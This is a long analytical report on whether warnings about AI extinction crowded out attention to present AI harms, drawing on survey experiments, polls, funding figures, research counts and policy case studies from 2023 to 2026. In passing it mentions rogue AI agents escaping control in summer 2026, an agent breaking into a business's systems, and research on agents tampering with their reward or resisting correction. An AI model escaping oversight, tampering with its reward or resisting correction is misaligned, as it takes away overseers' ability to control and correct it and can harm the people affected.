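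Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. The 3,000 Americans in Study 1 rated "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up how probable a problem was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions about each outcome: how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The 4,800 Americans in Study 3 answered all three questions.

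The table shows how reading headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. A P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. They tested 69, so without an adjustment, three or four would probably have passed the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if none were true.

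| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
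| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines had some effect, since people who read them thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings of present harms mostly rose a little too. Only the rise in Study 1 held up after the adjustment, so this is weak support for Scott Alexander's idea that the two worries are complements. If the distraction claim were true, though, we would expect the ratings to fall.

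The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People who had read about extinction thought present harms were no less likely, but that they would matter less. This is very close to what Buolamwini feared, that a huge hypothetical danger would make a real one look small.

Study 3 tested the same question on more people and found a rise of 0.11. Its P value implies that the true effect in that study was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the 0.42 in Study 2 is unlikely. But Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and had each person rate every statement about present harms, not just one as in Study 2. The simple average of the two results is a fall of roughly 0.15 points, less than 2% of the scale's range. If extinction headlines do make present harms look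 smaller, the effect on a reader is probably slight.

The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that talk about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

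Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, even after reading about extinction. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because extinction would kill everyone. Perhaps many of them did not picture extinction, or perhaps a ten-point scale is too narrow to show how much worse it would be.

Participants in the experiments read five headlines once and answered questions in the same survey, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of years of coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of public warnings about extinction, so the experiments could only measure the effect of a few more headlines. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples for sex and political views, but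 did not draw them at random from either country's population.

Ratings also let people call every harm serious, while an editor or committee chair has to leave some out. Studies 1 and 2 did ask people to rank harms, but the published test of distraction relies on the ratings. The experiments are good evidence about how readers react, but they barely test the argument by Richards and colleagues that institutions can attend to only a few problems at once.

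### Searches and followers in 2023

In December 2023, the blog post on which Swoboda and colleagues later relied compared Google searches before and after that spring's warnings. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation, a measure of how much a series normally varies. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by a full standard deviation, and searches for the AI Now Institute rose by almost as much. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by half a standard deviation, but some AI safety groups also campaign against those weapons.

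The popularity of ChatGPT could explain most of these rises. To allow for this, the post used a causal model in which searches for a subject depend on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and other influences. It estimated how much a rise in searches about existential risk changed searches for each of 14 subjects, people and organisations, with general interest in AI held constant.

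Most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. The only clear fall was in searches for copyright, at 0.3 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.44). The estimate for "AI ethics" was also just below zero.

The result for copyright is hard to interpret. People look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI, and searches for it grew more than those for any other subject on the list, by 1.3 standard deviations. The negative estimate means only that they grew less than the model would otherwise have predicted. The result may still reflect real distraction, since the use of artists' work to train AI was one of the harms that Gebru and colleagues accused the pause letter of ignoring.

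The model has a more general weakness, which the post's author admitted. It assumes that only general interest in AI influences both kinds of search. Suppose a chatbot threatens a user, and people who read about it search for both extinction and AI ethics. The model would treat one search as the cause of the other, although the incident caused both. A newspaper strike or a summer holiday could also reduce both kinds of search.

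Critics of the industry also gained Twitter followers faster after the warnings, with sudden jumps around that time for Bender, Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. This suggests that the quarrel gave critics a larger audience, perhaps because reporters wanted someone to argue against the warnings. The increase doesn't show that the new followers learned anything about benefit systems or hiring software.

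The post also compared the dispute with environmental politics, where climate change is the larger and more distant danger and air pollution already contributes to about a tenth of the world's deaths. Over the decade in which governments grew more worried about the climate, exposure to outdoor air pollution fell in richer countries and stayed about the same in poorer ones. Concern about a future danger evidently didn't stop rich countries from dealing with a present one, though they might have cleaned up their air faster without it.

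### What Americans worry about in 2026

Those figures stop at the end of 2023, and Americans have since heard much more about extinction. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked them every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT and the best-known warnings arrived at almost the same time, so either could have caused the rise. But if the warnings had gradually reduced people's concern about AI in ordinary life, the figure should have fallen by now.

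Worry about extinction has meanwhile grown among American liberals but not among conservatives. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults told YouGov (2023) that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share among conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

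That split could be used to test whether fear of extinction displaces other worries. If it does, liberals should have lost more interest in biased software or surveillance over those three years than conservatives did. A pollster would need to have asked the same people, or at least similar people, about both subjects in both years, and would have to account for everything else that changed in American politics.

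Quinnipiac's polls allow a cruder comparison. It asked about AI in March 2026 and again in September, after the summer's escapes by rogue agents and the executives' calls for a slowdown. In September, 73% said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But 53% also thought AI would do more harm than good in their own daily lives, almost the same share as in March, so worry about present AI had not noticeably eased.

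When people in the same poll were asked to choose between two dangers, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The first danger includes somebody using AI to design a pathogen, which AI safety researchers also worry about, so the result doesn't show that people are more worried about present harms than future ones.

Americans also seem to want the government to deal with both. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too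 fast*). Most also considered limiting environmental harm highly important. Like the ratings in the Zurich experiments, these questions are limited because nobody had to give up one goal to support another.

Some worries about present harms have grown quickly. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs. The figure had been 56% in April 2025, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026), and the share who feared for their own job had risen from 21% to 30%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also describes growing worry about job losses. The rise seems recent, however. YouGov found that the share of workers worried about losing their job or some hours to AI stayed around 35% from July 2023 until 2025.

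Job losses are hard to classify as either a present or a future harm. AI has already taken some jobs, but many people who worry about work are thinking about the next few years. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a trucker who imagined self-driving lorries running up and down his local motorway day and night. His fear is about the future, but it is much closer to the issues that critics of the industry want politicians to discuss than to extinction.

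Privacy and misinformation worry more people than extinction does. In a March 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance, while 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that voters in an April Fox News poll thought, by 63% to 13%, that AI hurt privacy more than it helped.

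After three years of talk about superintelligence, people are also wary of the kind of software in the Workday case. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that between 45% and 54% of Americans think nobody should use AI at all for hiring, loans, parole and similar decisions. Fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without human supervision. Opposition to data centres is stronger still. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported that 65% of respondents to Quinnipiac's March poll opposed building one for AI in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water and noise.

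Polls like these can make worry look more politically important than it is. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from early summer 2026. About 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Few people seem to have been letting fear of extinction decide their vote, so it can't have displaced many of their other concerns. But the 6% also includes anyone who chose AI because of bias, jobs or data centres, so neither extinction nor present harms from AI were a leading concern for many voters at that time.

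### What newspapers printed

None of this shows what newspapers printed. Coverage of biased software could shrink even while readers kept worrying about it, as happened with climate change during the pandemic. The next family to lose its benefits because of such software would then have more trouble getting anyone to look into its case.

There is much less research on media coverage of AI than there is polling. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often involves existential themes. That supports critics who say extinction got a lot of coverage. But a count of headlines from one period cannot show what editors would have printed instead, and an article with a frightening headline may be about fraud or lost jobs.

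A more convincing study would follow the same newspapers for several years and sort their AI stories by the harm they describe. Researchers could then see whether stories about benefits, policing or hiring became rarer, or moved to less prominent pages, in the weeks after a major warning. Such a study might well find some distraction, because an editor is more likely to drop a story for lack of space than a reader is to forget about her privacy after seeing five headlines.

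### Grants and budgets

Foundations kept funding groups that work on present harms after extinction became a mainstream subject. In August 2023, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. Ford also gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three years in 2021. The MacArthur Foundation increased its two-year grants to AI for the People, another such group, from $200,000 to $350,000.

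A foundation can take many months to approve a grant, so it may have decided on some of these grants before the warnings. A few well-known organisations may also have done better than the rest of the field. But larger pledges followed. That November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and its use in the public interest. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme that covers democracy, work, education and the arts.

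Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder with roots in effective altruism, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals in early 2025. That is less than half of what Humanity AI promised per year on average. But the call was only one of the funder's programmes, and AI companies also pay for a lot of safety research. Humanity AI's total also includes money for schools and artists that will do little for someone denied a loan by an algorithm. These figures therefore don't show which field has more money.

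Public money is just as hard to compare. Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, and most of its work concerns severe risks, though it also studies AI's effects on society. In the United States, the National Science Foundation cancelled hundreds of research grants in April 2025, including many on misinformation or diversity. Some research on present harms therefore lost money, but the cause was the Trump administration's hostility to those subjects rather than fear of superintelligence. The same administration opposed a slowdown in AI development the following year.

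Philanthropic money for work on present harms seems to have grown since 2023. It might have grown faster without the warnings about extinction, and grant totals cannot rule that out. But Ford and MacArthur were not major funders of work on extinction, so money for that work mostly came from others. Critics who think the warnings took money from groups working on present harms would have a stronger case if they found a foundation that had switched from funding work on bias to funding work on extinction. Interviews with programme officers might identify one.

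### What researchers study

Safety and ethics papers have been about equally common at the main AI conferences. Of the papers from 2020 to 2025 that Roytburg and Miller collected, 2,874 matched only their safety keywords, 2,959 matched only their ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. That would be surprising if safety had left ethics short of researchers. However, the totals cover the whole period, so they might not show a late shift towards safety.

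The totals also depend on where Roytburg and Miller looked. Two of the conferences specialise in the ethics of AI and its effects on society, and they supplied 1,349 of the papers. If most of those were about ethics, safety papers clearly outnumbered ethics papers at the general AI conferences, which are more prestigious. Roytburg and Miller also left out companies' self-published reports and papers not yet accepted by a conference, and a good deal of safety research appears only in those forms. The true balance probably leans further towards safety than it does in their totals.

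Their evidence for a divide between the fields is solid, but the divide is smaller than it sounds. They measured how many steps through shared co-authors separate one researcher from another. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected that closely. Ethics researchers are evidently poorly connected to each other as well as to safety researchers.

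Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between them. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from a few prolific people who would connect almost any two groups in the network. Roytburg and Miller mention the distraction argument as one reason for the divide but do not try to judge whether it is correct. Co-authorship could not settle that question, because two groups can work apart without either taking anything from the other.

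Most safety papers are not about extinction, though the comparison between the fields also assumes that they are. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "guardrails", "testing" and "explainability". A paper on stopping a chatbot from giving out dangerous instructions counts as safety research, even though it may reduce a present harm.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 such papers in detail, drawn from searches of two large databases and from the references of 11 influential papers. It sorted them by the kind of risk each one addressed. The most common risk was noise and outliers, meaning errors and unusual cases in the data that make a system perform badly. For example, a model trained on wrongly labelled medical scans could harm a patient even if it has no goals of its own.

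The second most common concern was a lack of monitoring, which included privacy violations and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Others included deliberate attacks that trick a model into mistakes, and robots or other agents that do something dangerous while learning by trial and error. The smallest of the eight categories was undesirable behaviour, such as an agent tampering with its own reward or resisting correction. This category included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

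The method partly explains this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for variations on "safe", "robust" and "align", and because "robust" is a common word in machine learning, the search brought in a lot of ordinary engineering research. They left out the online forums where people who fear extinction often publish, and included few papers that had not been peer reviewed. Their search also ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so it missed later research. They acknowledge all of these limits. Their review describes peer-reviewed safety research up to 2023 rather than the movement that warns of extinction, and newer work on agents would probably enlarge some of the smaller categories.

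It still weakens any argument that counts every safety paper as a loss to people AI harms now. Research on monitoring or unreliable data might have helped officials in the Dutch benefits scandal question the model's outputs. But a safety researcher is less likely than an ethics researcher to ask whether the tax authority should have been scoring families at all.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think the focus on existential risk has "perhaps" overshadowed decades of engineering that made AI more reliable, and may drive away researchers who care about safety but do not expect an existential catastrophe. They also fear that people who reject predictions of extinction will resist safety measures in general. If they are right, some of the harm from talk of extinction could fall on AI safety researchers whose work on faulty data or unexplained decisions has nothing to do with superintelligence.

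## Have governments neglected present harms in favour of future ones?

Governments have neglected some of AI's present harms, but warnings about extinction explain only a small part of this. Politicians who wanted less regulation in general were behind most of the decisions to drop or delay protections between 2023 and 2026, and they often did the same to protections against future risks. The critics' best examples come from bodies that had to choose a subject, such as a summit or a research institute.

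### A test for crowding out

Concern about future risks has crowded out present harms in policy only if a government dropped or weakened a measure against present harms because a measure against future risks took its place. Showing why a measure was dropped or weakened is much harder than showing that it was. An official's stated reasons are useful evidence of the cause, as is a budget or timetable that the two measures had to share. The order of events can also rule out some explanations.

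If a government weakens its measures against present and future harms at the same time, the cause is probably something other than warnings about future harms, such as competition with China or a turn to deregulation. But comparing the two kinds of measure will miss a bill that was never written because the staff who might have written it were busy with superintelligence. So weakening both is evidence that the warnings did not crowd out work on present harms, but it does not prove they had no effect.

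### Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

The British government devoted most of the discussion of risk at the 2023 Bletchley summit to severe dangers. Three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk: misuse, unpredictable advances in AI's abilities and loss of control. The fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

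The organisers had explained their choice in advance, writing that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, and that existing international processes and each country's own policies were the best way to deal with those problems. Swoboda and colleagues think such a focus is to be expected at an international meeting, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss or air pollution. But the comparison suits some harms better than others. Discrimination by AI isn't obviously a local matter, since a company can sell the same hiring software in thirty countries.

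The organisers' defence also depends on what Britain did at home, which was little. A white paper of March 2023 left existing regulators to apply principles such as fairness, without a new law. The government published it only a week after the pause letter, so it must have settled the policy before the warnings became prominent. Ministers had also been consulting since 2021 on loosening the limits on fully automated decisions about people. Parliament loosened them in 2025, under a different party, in an Act that also made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. The Act therefore weakened one protection against present harms and added another, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

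Later summits focused much less on extinction. In Paris in February 2025, the French hosts built the programme around work, culture, public-interest AI, trust and global governance, and the closing statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. In New Delhi a year later, safe and trusted AI was one of seven official themes.

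If talk of extinction had been stopping governments from acting on present harms, they should have done more about those harms once that talk subsided. The Bletchley summit did take several hours of ministers' time away from present harms. The later summits in Paris and New Delhi spent more time on jobs, energy and inclusion, but this produced no binding protection.

### Biden's order and its repeal

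President Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It required companies to tell the government about safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to cover future frontier models. It also directed agencies to address discrimination by landlords, benefit programmes and federal contractors that use AI. Buolamwini, who had warned that autumn about hypothetical harms drawing away legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive".

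Members of Congress also paid attention to present harms. Between June and November 2023, just after the extinction statement, they introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including privacy, workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes. Introducing a bill takes little work, so this is better evidence of interest than of effort.

President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In March, *Wired* reported that new instructions to researchers working with the AI Safety Institute at NIST had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". Civil-society groups had asked NIST, a standards agency, to cover the full range of algorithmic harms. In April, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, the legal theory behind much of the Workday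 lawsuit. His administration was hostile to work on both present and future harms, as you would expect from deregulation and a dislike of diversity policies.

By December 2026 the administration was in effect deciding whether companies could release advanced models, and a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Biden's civil-rights provisions, by contrast, have not returned. Critics could reasonably say this neglects present harms in favour of future ones. But Trump had removed those provisions more than a year before the summer's escapes made frontier models an urgent issue in Washington, and he would presumably oppose them even if nobody feared superintelligence.

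The most important law Congress has passed on AI harms so far also addresses a present harm. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier models.

### Britain's institute changes its name

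The British institute gives critics a stronger case. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its early work included some tests for bias. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

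This meets most of the test. One body with one budget gave up work on a present harm to concentrate on severe dangers, and ministers openly gave that as the reason. But its work still covered fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms, so it did not simply move from present harms to future ones. The government also dropped the word "safety" from the body's name, which would be odd if fear of extinction were behind the decision. Vance had just shown impatience with the word in Paris, and many observers suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington.

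The government's funding looks worse for it than the institute's name. In 2023 the government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute. In February 2024 it offered £10 million to help all of Britain's regulators build AI expertise. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the regulator that enforces discrimination law, reported in 2024 that its budget had stayed at about £17 million a year since 2016. The institute didn't cause that freeze, which began seven years before it existed. Still, when ministers found new money for AI, they gave most of it to the study of severe risks and very little to the people who would investigate a biased hiring tool. It is unknown whether the regulators would have got more without the institute, because the money might have gone to supercomputers instead.

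### What Europe made compulsory

The EU's AI Act began as a law about present harms. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 concentrated on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, credit, benefits and policing. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, which became much more urgent after ChatGPT appeared. The Act they adopted in 2024 kept the rules on particular uses alongside the new ones.

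The details of how developers of general-purpose models could comply came later, in a code of practice. Early drafts, in late 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the main list of risks that makers of the most powerful models would have to assess, along with loss of control and cyberattacks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a secondary list. Under the final code, published that July, those companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other dangers, but need to go further only if they conclude that their model poses such a risk on a large enough scale.

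Discrimination therefore came off the compulsory list while loss of control stayed on. It's less clear that loss of control displaced discrimination, since both had been on the list for months and nothing limited its length. Companies wanted fewer obligations, and the drafters also had a reasonable argument that discrimination usually arises from particular uses of a model, which the Act's "high-risk" rules were supposed to cover.

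That argument became weaker when the EU delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It pointed out that the technical standards were not ready, and also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses that were struggling to compete. Meanwhile, job applicants have to rely on older equality and data protection laws.

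The rules for general-purpose models had begun on time in August 2025, so critics can fairly say that Europe put them first. But those rules apply to a small number of developers, many of them American, whereas the high-risk rules would affect a very large number of European employers, banks and public bodies. That difference explains the delay at least as well as any preoccupation with superintelligence. In February 2025 the Commission had also abandoned a proposal that would have helped people harmed by AI to sue, without replacing it with a measure on future risk.

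European politicians still acted on a present harm when it alarmed them. In early 2026, while negotiating the delay, the European Parliament and the member states both responded to the scandal over Grok's sexualised images by backing a ban on AI that produces such images of people without their consent.

### A narrower scientific report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, has moved in the direction critics feared. Its first full edition, in January 2025, had 13 sections on particular risks. Bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage and the concentration of the AI market each had a section, as did biological weapons and loss of control.

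The second edition, in February 2026, had eight such sections. It kept the sections on biological weapons and loss of control, and dropped the sections on those five other subjects. It still covered some present harms, including the use of AI-generated content for crime and abuse, and the effects on jobs. The experts had chosen to concentrate on emerging risks from the most capable systems.

This looks like the kind of competition Richards and colleagues described, because a group of experts with limited time kept the severe risks and dropped several ordinary ones. The loss is limited because a report doesn't directly protect anyone, and the United Nations created its own scientific panel on AI with a broader remit in 2025. But ministers who read only the International AI Safety Report will now learn less about biased decisions than they would have in 2025.

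### What American states have passed

American states have passed far more laws on present harms than on frontier AI. By mid-2025, 47 states had laws on deepfakes. Most of these laws covered sexual images or elections, and 28 states had one on elections. At least six states passed laws on chatbots in 2025. California and New York required the makers of AI companions to respond to signs that a user is suicidal, Maine required businesses to tell customers when they are talking to a machine, and Illinois, Nevada and Utah restricted chatbots that offer therapy or mental-health support.

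By contrast, only three states have frontier-safety laws comparable to the main federal proposals: California, New York and Illinois. Illinois was the most recent, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the Illinois bill in the same few weeks of 2026 as a White House order on AI security. Counting this way gives a one-page ban on fake election videos the same weight as a long statute, but the gap between 47 and three is still very wide.

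The record on hiring software is much poorer. Illinois passed a law against discriminatory hiring software in 2024 and Colorado passed a broader one, but few other states followed. Laws on hiring software affect nearly every large employer, unlike laws on sexual deepfakes, which inconvenience hardly any legitimate businesses. In March 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on AI discrimination because he thought it would burden businesses and discourage innovation. Virginia had no frontier AI law that could have taken the bill's place.

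California offers critics a better example. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of AI to discipline and dismiss workers, two weeks after signing the state's frontier law. The timing fits the distraction claim, but Newsom objected that the bill was too broad, and California's civil-rights regulator had brought in rules on discrimination by hiring software that same month. He also signed the chatbot law on the day of the veto. It seems more likely that he chose between bills according to their cost to employers than that concern about frontier AI made him lose interest in its present harms.

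### How Colorado's law shrank

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was the most ambitious American law on AI discrimination. It covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and other important services. Companies that developed or used AI for these decisions would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most companies using it would have had to assess their systems' effects every year. If a decision went against someone, they would have been able to correct wrong information and appeal to a human.

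Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law reluctantly and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They couldn't agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. That December, the president singled out the law in an order as an example of harmful state regulation, and in April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against it.

The next month, legislators replaced the Act before it had taken effect. The new version, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the yearly assessments. People will still be told that software played a part in a decision, and if the decision goes against them, they can ask for an explanation and a human review. Those rights might have helped some of the Dutch families who never found out why a model had picked them. But they leave it to the person who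 was refused to challenge the decision, and that person will rarely know how the software treated everyone else.

This is probably the most serious retreat on a present harm in any American state, but it doesn't meet the test for crowding out. No frontier law replaced the Act, and the people who weakened it cited costs to employers, start-ups and schools, and competition with other states.

### What the federal bills cover

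The main federal bills of late 2026 look more like what critics describe. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered fraud, education, jobs and the energy efficiency of data centres as well as frontier models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, which updated only the "Commerce-focused portions" of the draft, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. The new bill left out the provisions on fraud and energy.

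That is less damning than it sounds, because the draft had borrowed many of its other provisions from separate bipartisan bills, which their sponsors could still pursue. And even the full draft would have done little about biased decisions. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that the draft left most companies that use AI, rather than develop it, outside its direct scope. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that states would largely have kept their authority over consumer uses.

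The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that the July bill was narrow. It applied to companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and placed heavier duties on those that spent the most on AI. Large developers would have to publish a safety plan, be audited yearly and report serious incidents. The very largest would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether they were controlling catastrophic risk.

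The bill defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also had to contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. If a frontier model had rejected a million job applicants because of their race, they might have lost billions of dollars in wages, but the bill would not have counted this as a catastrophe because nobody would have died and no property would have been damaged. It also would not have counted the estimated three million sexualised images that Grok produced. The bill left such cases to general laws and to the states, which would have kept their power to regulate how people use AI and to protect children.

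Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim and colleagues compare it with two newer bills. The revised act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, and his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, presented it as a check on the "most dangerous" AI development.

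The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes further: it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use, and would let officials limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Most of these measures would not begin for 18 months. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. None of the three bills would now override stronger state laws.

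The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. This could help with at least one present harm, since a business could sue the developer of an agent that broke into its systems. But going by the descriptions from their sponsors and from Hashim and colleagues, none of the three bills would require employers to check their hiring software for bias, limit police use of face recognition, or make data centres pay for their effect on local electricity bills.

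These are large omissions, but there's little sign that the three bills displaced anything. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Congress was failing to pass AI bills in general. On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a framework for "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

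Critics have more reason to worry about a letter sent to Senate leaders that September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) signed it, along with safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and consumer and civic groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause. They asked for binding standards for advanced AI as a minimum, and mentioned extra protection for children who use chatbots among the other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". In this letter at least, groups that mostly work on present harms had agreed to put severe risks first. It would be a clear case of crowding out if Congress passed a law on frontier AI and dropped its bills on children and chatbots as a result. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law or dropped those bills.

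The table applies the test to each case.

| Case | What happened to present harms | Did future risks crowd them out? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | One of four risk roundtables | Yes, for time on the agenda; no law was lost |
| Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025–26 | More discussion, no binding commitments | No; future risks also got less attention |
| Biden's order and its repeal | Covered in 2023, revoked in 2025 | No; Trump revoked both parts together |
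| Britain's institute, 2025 | Gave up work on bias, kept fraud and child abuse | Partly; American politics may also have mattered |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Discrimination left the compulsory list | Possibly; pressure to limit obligations is as likely a cause |
| EU high-risk rules | Delayed from August 2026 | Probably not; cost and missing standards explain it better |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Bias, privacy and three other subjects lost their sections | Yes, for space in the report |
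| State laws | Many on deepfakes, few on hiring | No clear case; cost to employers explains the gap better |
| Colorado's AI Act | Replaced by a weaker law before it took effect | No; no frontier law took its place |
| Federal bills, late 2026 | Mostly left to states and other bills | Not so far; none has passed |

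## Do AI companies gain from warning about their own products?

AI companies probably gain something from their warnings, including recruits, influence and the trust of cautious customers. But the warnings can also hurt them. Investors sold AI shares when several executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. Benefiting from a warning doesn't prove bad faith. A company that makes measles vaccine sells more when people fear measles, but its managers may also fear the disease.

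### Criti-hype and the sales pitch

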